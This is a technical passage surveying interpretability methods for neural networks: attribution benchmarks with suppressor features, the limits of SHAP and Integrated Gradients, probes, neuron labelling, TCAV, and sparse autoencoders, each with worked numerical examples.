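In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues also tested methods on artificial 8×8-pixel images. The signal that separated the two classes appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. All pixels had correlated noise. Any credit a method gave to the right half of the image was therefore a false positive.

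The team generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They graded each method by how often it scored a pixel with signal higher than a pixel without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the higher signal strengths, LIME and two methods that shuffle one feature at a time levelled off at around 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit backwards through the network, did moderately well. The pattern and methods derived from it came close to 1 at the strongest signal, where the classifiers were almost perfect.

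LIME, LRP and the shuffling methods gave the upper right corner of the image, which contained no signal, about as much importance as the upper left. LRP and the shuffling methods also gave the upper right much more importance than the lower left, which contained the signal without the distractor. These scores seem to reflect which features help cancel the distractor more than which features contain the signal.

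The pattern's success is less surprising given that the benchmark defines a pixel as important if it is associated with the class, which is almost exactly what the pattern estimates in this linear setting. Pattern-based maps for single images also looked much like the average map for the whole dataset and barely resembled the images they were meant to explain.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved to problems that linear models can't solve. Their 64×64-pixel images contained T-shaped and L-shaped blocks. In one task, the blocks varied in position and rotation. In an XOR task, the class depended on whether the two blocks had the same or opposite brightness signs. The backgrounds were random noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a network can use background pixels next to a block as suppressors, estimating the noise on the block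 from them and subtracting it.

They applied sixteen attribution methods to a linear model and two kinds of neural network. The methods usually located the blocks less accurately when the background was smoothed, and this was clearest for moving blocks. No method was best in every case. Networks with similar classification accuracy could also produce very different attribution maps, so a good test score did not guarantee an accurate explanation.

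However, the comparison of backgrounds is confounded, because Clark and colleagues adjusted the signal's strength separately for each background to keep classification accuracy high. For moving blocks, the signal's weight was 0.575 with random noise and 0.375 with smoothed noise, so a fainter block might explain part of the drop. Gjølbye and colleagues later removed this confound in a smaller version of the XOR task by holding the signal's weight at 0.2 while gradually changing the background from random to smoothed noise. Every method they compared got worse except their own, which supports the suppressor explanation.

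### Correcting scores with the training data

Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, extends the activation pattern to non-linear models. It first fits a linear model to the network around one input, as LIME does. It then measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output across training examples, giving more weight to those near the input. This produces a separate pattern for each input.

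They illustrate it with three inputs:

x₁ = s₁ + d
x₂ = s₂ − d
x₃ = d

The label is the sign of s₁ × s₂, so x₃ is a suppressor. The best classifier calculates (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. Its gradient is proportional to (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), so x₃ almost always receives credit. The covariance of x₃ with the local linear model's output is

Var(d) × [s₂ − s₁ + (s₁ − s₂)] = 0

In a simulation, PatternLocal's score for x₃ was indeed almost zero. The exact cancellation assumes that the inputs vary together near the chosen point as they do in the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood the inputs are almost uncorrelated, so this assumption fails and the method returns something close to the original weights. PatternLocal therefore needs a fairly wide neighbourhood, which makes the explanation less local.

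On the block images, PatternLocal beat all other methods on the XOR task and on moving blocks against random noise. On moving blocks against smoothed noise, it beat the other attribution methods, but simple edge detectors matched or beat it.

The results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how far the importance each method assigned would have to move to match the lesions, and how much of it fell outside them. Lower is better on both measures. PatternLocal and LIME scored image patches, while Integrated Gradients scored single pixels.

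| Method | Distance, all scores | Outside lesions, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Outside lesions, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

PatternLocal improved on LIME throughout, but it had the shortest distance of all methods only among the highest scores. Among those scores, Integrated Gradients still assigned less importance outside the lesions on average, although its results varied widely between scans.

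The researchers also tuned PatternLocal's settings on validation images for which they knew the right answer. They did the same for the other methods with settings to tune, so the comparison is reasonably fair. However, someone with real scans has no such answers to tune with. The method also needs training data in which the same position means roughly the same thing in every image, which is realistic for brain scans but much less so for ordinary photographs.

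### Edge detectors and randomised networks

Clark and colleagues compared sixteen attribution methods with an edge detector, which marks places where brightness changes sharply and has no access to the network. With smoothed backgrounds, the edge detector located the blocks better than nearly all the methods on the XOR task and on moving blocks. The moving blocks stood out strongly from their background, which favours an edge detector. Still, a map can look convincing because it outlines an object, even if it reflects nothing the network has learned.

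This concern goes back to an influential 2018 test in which Adebayo and others computed saliency maps, which are attribution scores displayed as images, for trained networks and for networks with randomised weights. Wilming and colleagues recount in *Scrutinizing XAI* that some methods highlighted much the same features in both cases, often low-level ones such as edges. A map that barely changes when the weights are randomised can't be good evidence of what the network learned.

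Passing the test proves less, because a method can pass and still credit the suppressor, x₂. The gradient of x₁ − x₂ is (1, −1), so the gradient method gives x₂ a nonzero score. It still passes, because random weights would give a different gradient.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues report that attribution maps for images still often resemble the output of edge detectors. They say that weight randomisation, like some other checks, does not establish whether an explanation is correct, and they want tests against known answers instead. Such tests can reveal edge detection directly. In the brain scans, the lesions had no sharp boundaries, and almost all of the edge detectors' highest scores fell outside them.

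### What a score implies about the model

Those who defend crediting suppressors assume that attribution scores at least describe how the model responds to its inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients and SHAP can fail to do even that. They mention researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on the measured survival benefit. In general, a score of zero does not imply that a feature has no effect.

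Their theorem covers methods that are complete, in the sense defined above, and linear. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients (for suitably smooth models) and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also requires some baseline values to lie outside the range where we want to know the model's behaviour. The class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

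For a model with one input, completeness fixes the input's score as the model's output at that input minus its average output at the baseline. Suppose the input is 0 and the baseline is 1. One model equals x between −0.2 and 0.2, another equals −x in the same range, and both bend back to reach 0 at x = 1. Both receive a score of 0 − 0 = 0, although near 0 one output rises with the input and the other falls. The proof generalises this by showing that, for any behaviour near the input and any score, the model can be changed elsewhere to produce that score.

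The score alone is not enough to tell such models apart. In the worst case, any rule that uses only the score does no better than guessing whether the output rises or falls, or whether it depends on the feature at all. The gradient is enough to settle both questions for small enough changes, because it doesn't depend on distant baselines.

A worst-case theorem may not describe how trained networks behave, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they changed single features by up to 10 percent of their range and recorded the effect on the output. They then used the attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME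 did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. These results may understate what saliency maps convey, because the image tests treated single pixels as features and people usually read the maps by region.

The alternative they propose is to ask the model directly. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, one changes the feature at random many times and checks whether the output changes. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, n trials detect a change of size ε somewhere within a distance δ with a probability of at least

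1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

This test never gives a false positive. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials detect the dependence on a single feature 92 percent of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 percent requires roughly 20,000 trials.

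### Rankings that change with retraining

Scores can also differ between models that perform equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a lending model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Across 20 training runs that differ only in random seed, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and debt-to-income ratio first in the rest. A rejected applicant would get a different reason depending on the seed.

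They prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it matches the model's own attribution scores.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same after retraining.
- It is complete, which here means that it puts every pair of features in order (Bilodeau and colleagues use the word differently).

The main assumption is that training can produce equally good models whose scores rank two features in opposite orders. A stable ranking is the same for both models, so if it places one feature above the other, it contradicts one model's scores. The proof assistant Lean has checked this argument.

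Correlation alone does not guarantee such reversals. If one of two correlated features is clearly more useful, every good model may rank it first. Caraker and colleagues derive the reversals for interchangeable features, which are equally likely to rank first. Their estimates of how unequal the scores become need further assumptions about the type of model. In an idealised account of gradient boosting, which builds a model from many decision trees in sequence, the feature that the first tree happens to pick gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is their correlation, or about 5.3 times as much at a correlation of 0.9. For neural networks, the imbalance depends on the random starting weights.

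The problem seems to be common. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent had unstable rankings. The true share is probably higher because the survey had low statistical power. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 trained models and reporting a tie when the remaining difference is too small to trust.

Averaging rankings across networks gives a stable picture of which features this kind of training tends to favour, but it may not describe any one network. If one network uses only income and another uses only the debt ratio, each network's own ranking may be right, while the average shows a tie that is true of neither. To learn what a particular network uses, a researcher has to examine that network and accept that the answer may change after retraining.

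## Matching activations to named concepts

Attribution methods score pixels or table columns, while another family of methods starts from the words people use to describe images, such as "striped" or "red". A researcher collects examples that people have labelled with a concept, records the network's activations for them, and looks for a neuron or a direction that separates these examples from other inputs.

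### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is positive:

probe(h) = w · h + b

A probe's accuracy depends partly on what the probe itself can learn. If each activation has 2,048 numbers, a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of 1,000 examples, even a random one. Testing on new examples reveals this memorisation only if they differ enough from the training examples, and in text they often don't, because the same words recur.

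John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to deal with this. If the probe's real task is to read parts of speech, the control task gives each word a random label and keeps it fixed, so that "dog" might always belong to group 7. These groups mean nothing, so the probe can only learn them word by word. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

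Suppose a large probe scores 95 percent on parts of speech and 90 percent on the control task, while a small one scores 94 and 65 percent. The small probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 29 points, compared with 5 for the large probe, so its result is better evidence that the activations themselves separate parts of speech. Even so, the result shows only that the network encodes the feature.

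### Labelling neurons

A probe starts with a concept and looks for it in the activations. Neuron labelling starts with a neuron and looks for a concept that describes it. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that most labelling methods solve the same problem. Given the neuron's response f and a list C of candidate concepts, they choose

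ĉ = the concept c in C with the largest sim(f, c)

Here sim is a measure of similarity, calculated on a set of test images. The same formula works for a direction in activation space.

In the simplest case, f is 1 for the 5 percent of images that activate the neuron most and 0 for the rest, while c is 1 if the image shows the concept. Accuracy is the share of images on which f and c agree. The F1 score leaves out the images on which both are 0:

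F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + neuron only + concept only)

The choice between the two scores matters a lot for rare concepts. Yan and colleagues simulated a common concept and a rare one with the frequencies below, and we can calculate both scores from these.

| | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron active, concept present | 3% | 0.09% |
| Neuron active, concept absent | 2% | 4.91% |
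| Neuron inactive, concept present | 2% | 0.01% |
| Neuron inactive, concept absent | 93% | 94.99% |
| Accuracy | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The rare concept is present in fewer than 2 percent of the images that activate the neuron, so it would be a poor label. Its accuracy is still 0.951, because the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent on most images.

Yan and colleagues also prove how far a score measured on n test images can be from its true value. For accuracy, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error for every concept on the list is at most

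r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

where |C| is the number of concepts. The chosen concept's true score is then at most 2r below the best on the list. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and 95 percent confidence, r is 0.023 and 2r is 0.046. This is five times the difference in accuracy between the good and the terrible label above, and guaranteeing the right choice between them would take about 250,000 images. For recall, the share of a concept's images that activate the neuron, n counts only the images that show the concept. A concept present in one image per thousand would appear about ten times in 10,000 images, and r would be 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

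The guarantee also covers only similarity on images like the test images. Yan and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model with a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that responds instead to a hospital's markings. If the markings and the opacity nearly always occur together in the data, the wrong label has high similarity, and more data of the same kind will not help detect the error.

Yan and colleagues test how much a neuron's label depends on the choice of test images. They resample the images 100 times, repeat the labelling each time, and keep the most frequent labels until these account for 95 of the runs. They prove a lower bound on the probability that the resulting set contains the right concept, assuming that this concept is on the list of candidate concepts and that its similarity exceeds every other concept's by a fixed margin. On ResNet-50, labels from Network Dissection, which compares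 a neuron's active image regions with annotated objects, were fairly stable and concrete. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text, gave more varied and abstract labels, such as "fostering".

### Testing with concept activation vectors

A label for a neuron does not show whether the concept affects the output. In 2018 Been Kim and others introduced a method that tries to measure this, called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. It has six steps:

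1. Collect images that show the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images.
2. Record the activation of every image at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to it, pointing towards the concept's examples.
4. Take images of one class, such as zebras. For each image x with activation a, calculate how fast the class score g changes as the activation moves along v: S(x) = ∇g(a) · v.
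5. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of these images for which S(x) is positive.
6. Repeat the procedure with other random images, and test whether the scores differ from those of vectors trained on random images alone.

A score near 1 means moving towards the concept nearly always raises the class score, and a score near 0 means it rarely does. A score near 0.5 suggests no consistent effect.

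The score keeps the sign of each S(x) and discards its size. Suppose four zebra images have the following values of S(x) for three concept vectors of equal length:

| Concept | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 4 | 3 | 5 | −1 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Grass | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 1 |
| Mane | 6 | 5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

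Grass gets the highest score, although its average effect is about 180 times smaller than that of stripes. The mane seems to have no consistent effect, although its average effect is almost as large as that of stripes. The advantage of using only the sign is that the length of v, an arbitrary result of the classifier's settings, doesn't matter. Giving all vectors the same length would also achieve this, while preserving the sizes of the effects.

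The choice of layer can also force an extreme score. If only linear steps lie between the layer and the class score, the gradient is the same for every image. S(x) is then also the same for every image, so the score has to be 0 or 1.

### Layers, correlated concepts and position

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) tests concept vectors on a synthetic dataset called Elements. Each image contains several objects that vary in properties such as colour, shape, texture and position, and the researchers choose which properties define each class.

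They asked whether vectors for the same concept in two layers have the same effect on the network. If f turns the activations of one layer into those of a later one, the vectors v₁ and v₂ agree when

f(a₁ + v₁) = f(a₁) + v₂

for every activation a₁. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires f to be the sum of a linear function and one that repeats itself at intervals of exactly v₁, which is unlikely in a trained network. In a ResNet-50, even a v₂ optimised for agreement did not reach it.

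TCAV scores from different layers can therefore contradict each other. In one Elements class, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although classifiers could detect crosses in both layers with over 93 percent accuracy. At least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority for 23 percent of concept-class pairs in Elements and 14 percent of those tested on ImageNet. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. If so, each score may be accurate for its own vector, but a score from one layer can't show whether the network as a whole uses the concept.

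Correlated concepts cause a different problem. The activation of network B from earlier, (s, 3c), encodes shape and colour, but the network uses only shape. Suppose three quarters of the examples of "red" are squares, while the random images contain all shapes and colours equally. A least-squares classifier trained on equal numbers of "red" and random images gives v ≈ (0.09, 0.11). The shape component is positive because being square is weak evidence that an image comes from the "red" set. Moving along v therefore raises the output for every image, so "red" gets a TCAV score of 1 for the class "square".

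Nicolson and colleagues found a similar effect in trained networks. When they made triangles the only red shapes in the training data, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, and "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". They attribute the high score to the overlap between the vectors, since the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This evidence is not quite conclusive, because every red shape in the data was a triangle, so a network could use red as extra evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. Changing the colour while keeping the shape would show whether the network does this.

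Concept vectors can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. Nicolson and colleagues trained some vectors on stripes on the left and others on stripes on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand vector got a high score, while the right-hand one often did no better than random vectors. This is useful for testing whether position matters to the network, but misleading if the examples of "striped" happen to have their stripes in one place.

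In Nicolson and colleagues' case study on skin cancer, TCAV scores looked right even though the concept vectors behind them were doubtful. Classifiers trained to separate examples of medical concepts from random images were only 50 to 65 percent accurate, where guessing would give about 50. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent when images without the concept replaced the random ones. With both sets of comparison images, many of the TCAV scores agreed across layers and matched medical expectations, with irregular features counting towards melanoma. But with the second set, the vectors for opposites such as "regular" and "irregular" blood vessels were often more similar to each other than to any other vector, probably because they shared comparison images. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical vectors can give meaningful scores.

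### Variation from the random images

The random images affect the result even when the concept's examples stay the same. A TCAV score might be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, according to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026). Wenkmann and Garreau prove, under mild conditions, that the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, tables and text, and on models that combine images and text, agree with this.

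The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stops falling as N grows, again because the score keeps only the sign of S(x). If an image's true S(x) is zero, a larger N brings the estimate closer to zero, but its sign is still random. If 20 percent of a class's images are like this and their signs flip together, the score can move by 0.2 however large N is. The variance of S(x) falls as 1/N, so a score that kept the size of S(x) would not have this problem.

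Wenkmann and Garreau recommend computing the vector as the difference between the average activations of the concept examples and the random examples, with as many random examples as possible to keep it stable. To stabilize the TCAV score, they recommend splitting the random examples into several independent sets and averaging the scores, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of sets. Averaging makes the score repeatable, but if the examples of "red" are mostly squares, every run has the same bias.

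### Pattern-based and disentangled vectors

A concept vector taken from a linear classifier is a filter, in the sense of the previous section, applied to a hidden layer. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) point out in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* that such a vector helps detect where a concept is present. Finding out how the output would respond to more of the concept requires moving the activation in the direction the concept itself moves it.

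Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, therefore replace the classifier's weights with the pattern, calculated here from the activations a and the concept labels t:

v = Cov(a, t) / Var(t)

When each label is simply "present" or "absent", this has the same direction as the difference between the two average activations.

An example like one of theirs shows what can go wrong without this change. Suppose the output is a₁ − a₂ and the concept raises both activations equally, so its direction is (1, 1) and it has no effect on the output. If unrelated noise has four times as much variance in a₁ as in a₂, the best linear separator gives a₁ a quarter of the weight it gives a₂, so v = (0.25, 1). The derivative of the output along v is then 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 for every image, and the TCAV score is 0, which wrongly suggests a strong negative influence. The pattern-based vector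 is (1, 1), which gives the correct derivative of zero.

Pahde and colleagues then compared the vectors in trained networks, using pairs of images that differed only in the concept to find its true direction. In every convolutional layer of a VGG16 network and on all three datasets, pattern-based vectors were closer to that direction than classifier-based vectors, but a standard classifier separated the examples better. They also trained networks on drawings of birds in which a single body part determined the class, so a correct method should give that part an extreme TCAV score. Pattern-based vectors gave it an extreme score in all three networks. Classifier-based vectors did so only in ResNet18, where extreme scores may mean little if only linear steps followed the layer.

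They also used the vectors to retrain networks not to rely on a spurious feature. They added timestamps to some melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset and measured accuracy on test images that all had a timestamp. ResNet18's accuracy rose from 54 to 73 percent with a pattern-based vector, and to at most 60 percent with a classifier-based one. But accuracy on clean images fell from 84 to 76 percent. On hand X-rays with altered brightness, a classifier-based vector did better, with 74 percent accuracy compared to 67 percent for a pattern-based one.

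Pattern-based vectors don't solve the problem of correlated concepts, and can make it worse. Suppose we compare the "red" examples for network B with blue images, half of them squares. Colour now separates the two sets perfectly, so a least-squares classifier gives shape no weight, correctly showing that "red" has no effect. The average activations are (0.5, 3) for the red images and (0, −3) for the blue ones. The pattern-based vector, (0.5, 6), still includes shape, so "red" again gets a score of 1.

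Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, address this by training the vectors for many concepts together. They add a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = L_concept + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the concept vectors, and the entries of CCᵀ measure how much each pair overlaps. The identity matrix I has zeros for every pair of different concepts, so the penalty pushes the vectors towards being at right angles to each other. The strength of the penalty is set by α.

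On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, the vectors became almost perpendicular and still detected the concepts nearly as well on average, though some concepts, such as "young", became harder to detect. Adding the original "necktie" vector to the activations of an image generator also produced moustaches and glasses, whereas the new vector added mainly a necktie. Erogullari and colleagues also trained a network on photographs in which timestamps predicted the label and often appeared alongside white boxes. Removing the original timestamp vector greatly reduced accuracy on clean images, whereas removing the new one made the network more robust to timestamps without such a large loss.

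The removal test is better evidence than the right angles between the directions, because the method produces those angles by design. A network may represent beards and moustaches in overlapping directions, and the penalty would then make them look more separate than they are.

### Correcting networks with concept vectors

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested concept vectors under harder conditions. Most of their training sets had only 800 images, and as few as eight showed a class without its usual spurious feature. One correction method projects the activations to remove variation along the spurious feature's vector. Another retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that vector.

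Both methods need examples labelled for the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender used either the true labels or labels inferred by clustering the network's attribution maps. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations of class and spurious feature, for the datasets where the inferred labels were usable.

| Dataset and spurious feature | Uncorrected | Projection, true labels | Projection, inferred labels | Penalty, true labels | Penalty, inferred labels |
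|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background (strong link) | 51.1 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Squares, background (weaker link) | 68.1 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| Smiling faces, watermark | 51.3 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 57.0 |
| Breast tissue, hospital's colour cast | 75.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 68.8 |

With true labels, projection improved every network, including those for the datasets not shown. The penalty often helped more but was less reliable, and with inferred labels it made the follicle network worse. The choice of settings depended partly on luck, because most validation sets had only two images from each rare group. Both methods also involved further training after the correction, so the improvements don't come from the concept vector alone.

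Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which doesn't use concept vectors, had the highest average accuracy on six of nine datasets when the other methods had true labels. It generates altered images that change the network's answer, and a teacher checks whether the true class has changed too. The method needs no labels for the spurious feature, but the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on unbiased data, so it supplied information the biased dataset lacked.

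### Features that nobody put on the list

When Delzer and Bender tried to infer labels for the hospital's colour cast, the clustering sometimes grouped images by a black bar that covered part of the picture. When they looked for gender in photographs of blond and non-blond people, the clustering often grouped them by background colour. Nobody had planned these features, and a researcher who tested only vectors for colour cast and gender would have had no reason to suspect them.

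The neuron-labelling formula has this limitation because it selects the best match in C even when every concept in C is wrong. Suppose a neuron responds to snow, but C contains only "wolf", "dog" and "sofa". If most of the snowy pictures show wolves, the method will label the neuron "wolf". Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best of a limited set of hypotheses may still be false.

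A low best score would be a sign that the list may be incomplete, but a high one doesn't prove that it is complete, since a missing concept might fit even better. A longer list helps only if someone thinks to add the right concept, and it also widens the error margin r. TCAV lets researchers define any concept they can collect examples for, but they still have to think of the concept.

### Is a direction that predicts a concept itself a concept?

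On Räz's account, having a concept means having certain abilities, and a network can have concepts without having a mind. The abilities include sorting things that fall under the concept from things that don't, and representing some of its relations to other concepts, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Räz accepts that there is evidence of networks learning these relations, such as a network that learned something like "airplane" while learning to recognise hangars and airfields.

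Räz doubts that current methods can reliably identify which concept a network has learned. They all rely on people to specify or recognise the concept from examples, and the same examples fit many concepts. Where we see a plane, a network may detect "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". Räz relates this to W. V. Quine's argument that pointing at things never fully settles what a word refers to.

The best reply is that researchers can test particular alternatives. Pictures of tubes with bars but no wings, and of planes without bars, would separate these two. Räz similarly proposes combining several methods and using synthetic data, but thinks this would only partly solve the problem. To predict when a network will fail, researchers only need to rule out alternatives that would lead to different answers. This is easier than settling the full meaning of a concept, but someone still has to think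 of the alternatives.

Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, is more optimistic about what networks contain. Boge argues that they develop "functional concept proxies", internal structures that sometimes give them abilities like those that concepts give people. This avoids the question of whether a network understands what a plane is. To count as a proxy, a structure must contribute to an ability, which is a higher standard than predicting a concept. The direction for colour in network B would not meet it, because the direction contributes nothing to the network's only task, even though it predicts colour perfectly.

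A critic can reply that a network could have the ability without having such a structure. It might recognise planes from dozens of small cues, none of which represents the concept "plane" by itself. A probe could still combine the cues into one accurate direction, and the researcher might mistake the probe's combination for the network's own. Defending the claim in a particular case would require showing that the network's later layers use that combination as a unit.

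Boge's claim is about what networks contain and Räz's is about what people can establish, so both could be right. Boge also thinks that some proxies may stand for features that researchers don't recognise. That would make Räz's problem harder, because researchers can't collect examples of a feature they haven't noticed.

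## Discovering features without labels

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break a layer's activations into a large set of directions without starting from a list of concepts. People then try to work out what each direction stands for.

### Superposition

A layer of 500 neurons has room for only 500 feature directions at right angles to each other, but language models seem to represent many more features than their layers have neurons. Anthropic researchers proposed the superposition hypothesis in 2022 to explain this. On this view, an activation is still a weighted sum of feature directions, but there are more directions than dimensions, so they have to overlap. The overlap does little harm because only a few features are active for any one input.

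For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0)
w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the network reads a feature by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products, and setting a negative total to zero. If only the first feature is active, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are active, their readings drop to 0.5. If all three are active, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were active. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a great many directions can be almost at right angles to each other, so several features can be active together with little interference.

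The first neuron in this example responds to all three features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) argues that this mixing makes single neurons poor units for explaining a language model, because an active neuron doesn't show which concept is present. Principal component analysis doesn't help, because it finds at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

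An SAE is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is a latent. For an activation h, the encoder calculates how active each latent is:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

It multiplies h by the latent's encoder weights, adds a constant, and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function). The decoder then adds up the latents' directions, each multiplied by the latent's activation:

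ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the latents' directions. Training adjusts both sets of weights to lower the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the latents' activations, so it favours using few latents and activating them weakly. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long directions.

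According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), dictionaries for language models usually have between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, with under 1 percent of them active for any given input. To interpret a latent, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most and describes what they have in common.

In an encouraging early test, Conjecture, an AI safety company, made artificial activations from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions. A simple SAE recovered these directions when the L1 penalty was within a fairly broad range. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE could rebuild the activations well without finding the right directions. Later results on artificial data have been less favourable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs, and three of them recovered only 7 to 9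 percent of the true features.

Newer designs replace the penalty with other ways of keeping the code sparse. Suppose an encoder's values for four latents, before any are set to zero, are 5, 4, 3 and −1 on one input and 1, 0.5, 0.2 and −2 on another.

| Version | Which latents stay active | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | All positive ones, while the penalty pushes training towards fewer | 5, 4, 3 | 1, 0.5, 0.2 |
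| TopK, k = 2 | The two largest for each input | 5, 4 | 1, 0.5 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | The four largest across both inputs | 5, 4, 3 | 1 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.4 | Those above a threshold learned for each latent | 5, 4, 3 | 1, 0.5 |

BatchTopK can spend more latents on a complicated input and fewer on a simple one, while TopK always spends the same number.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes Matryoshka SAEs, which change the loss instead. Like Russian dolls, they contain smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, for example the first 128 latents inside the first 512. Each dictionary has to rebuild the activation by itself, and training minimises the sum of their losses. This pushes general features into the first few latents, because the smallest dictionary has no room for specific ones.

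### When sparsity favours the wrong units

A sparse code doesn't have to use the same units as the network. In the earlier example of red and blue squares and circles, the activations are (s, c), where s and c are each +1 or −1. Latents can't have negative activations, so representing shape and colour separately takes four latents, one for each shape and one for each colour. Four latents can also represent the four combinations of shape and colour, with one latent for each.

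| Dictionary | Directions | How it rebuilds a red square, (1, 1) | Active latents | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Square (1, 0), circle (−1, 0), red (0, 1), blue (0, −1) | 1 × square + 1 × red | 2 | 2 |
| Combined | Red square (0.71, 0.71), blue square (0.71, −0.71), red circle (−0.71, 0.71), blue circle (−0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 × red square | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every input exactly, so their losses differ only in the penalty. The loss is 2α for the separate dictionary and 1.41α for the combined one, so training favours the combined dictionary. A TopK SAE with k = 1 has to use the combined dictionary. With k = 2, both dictionaries have zero loss, so the loss doesn't favour the right one.

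If the network's answer depends only on s, the combined dictionary has no latent for the feature the network uses. It divides squares between two latents, and someone reading their descriptions might conclude that the network groups inputs by combinations of shape and colour.

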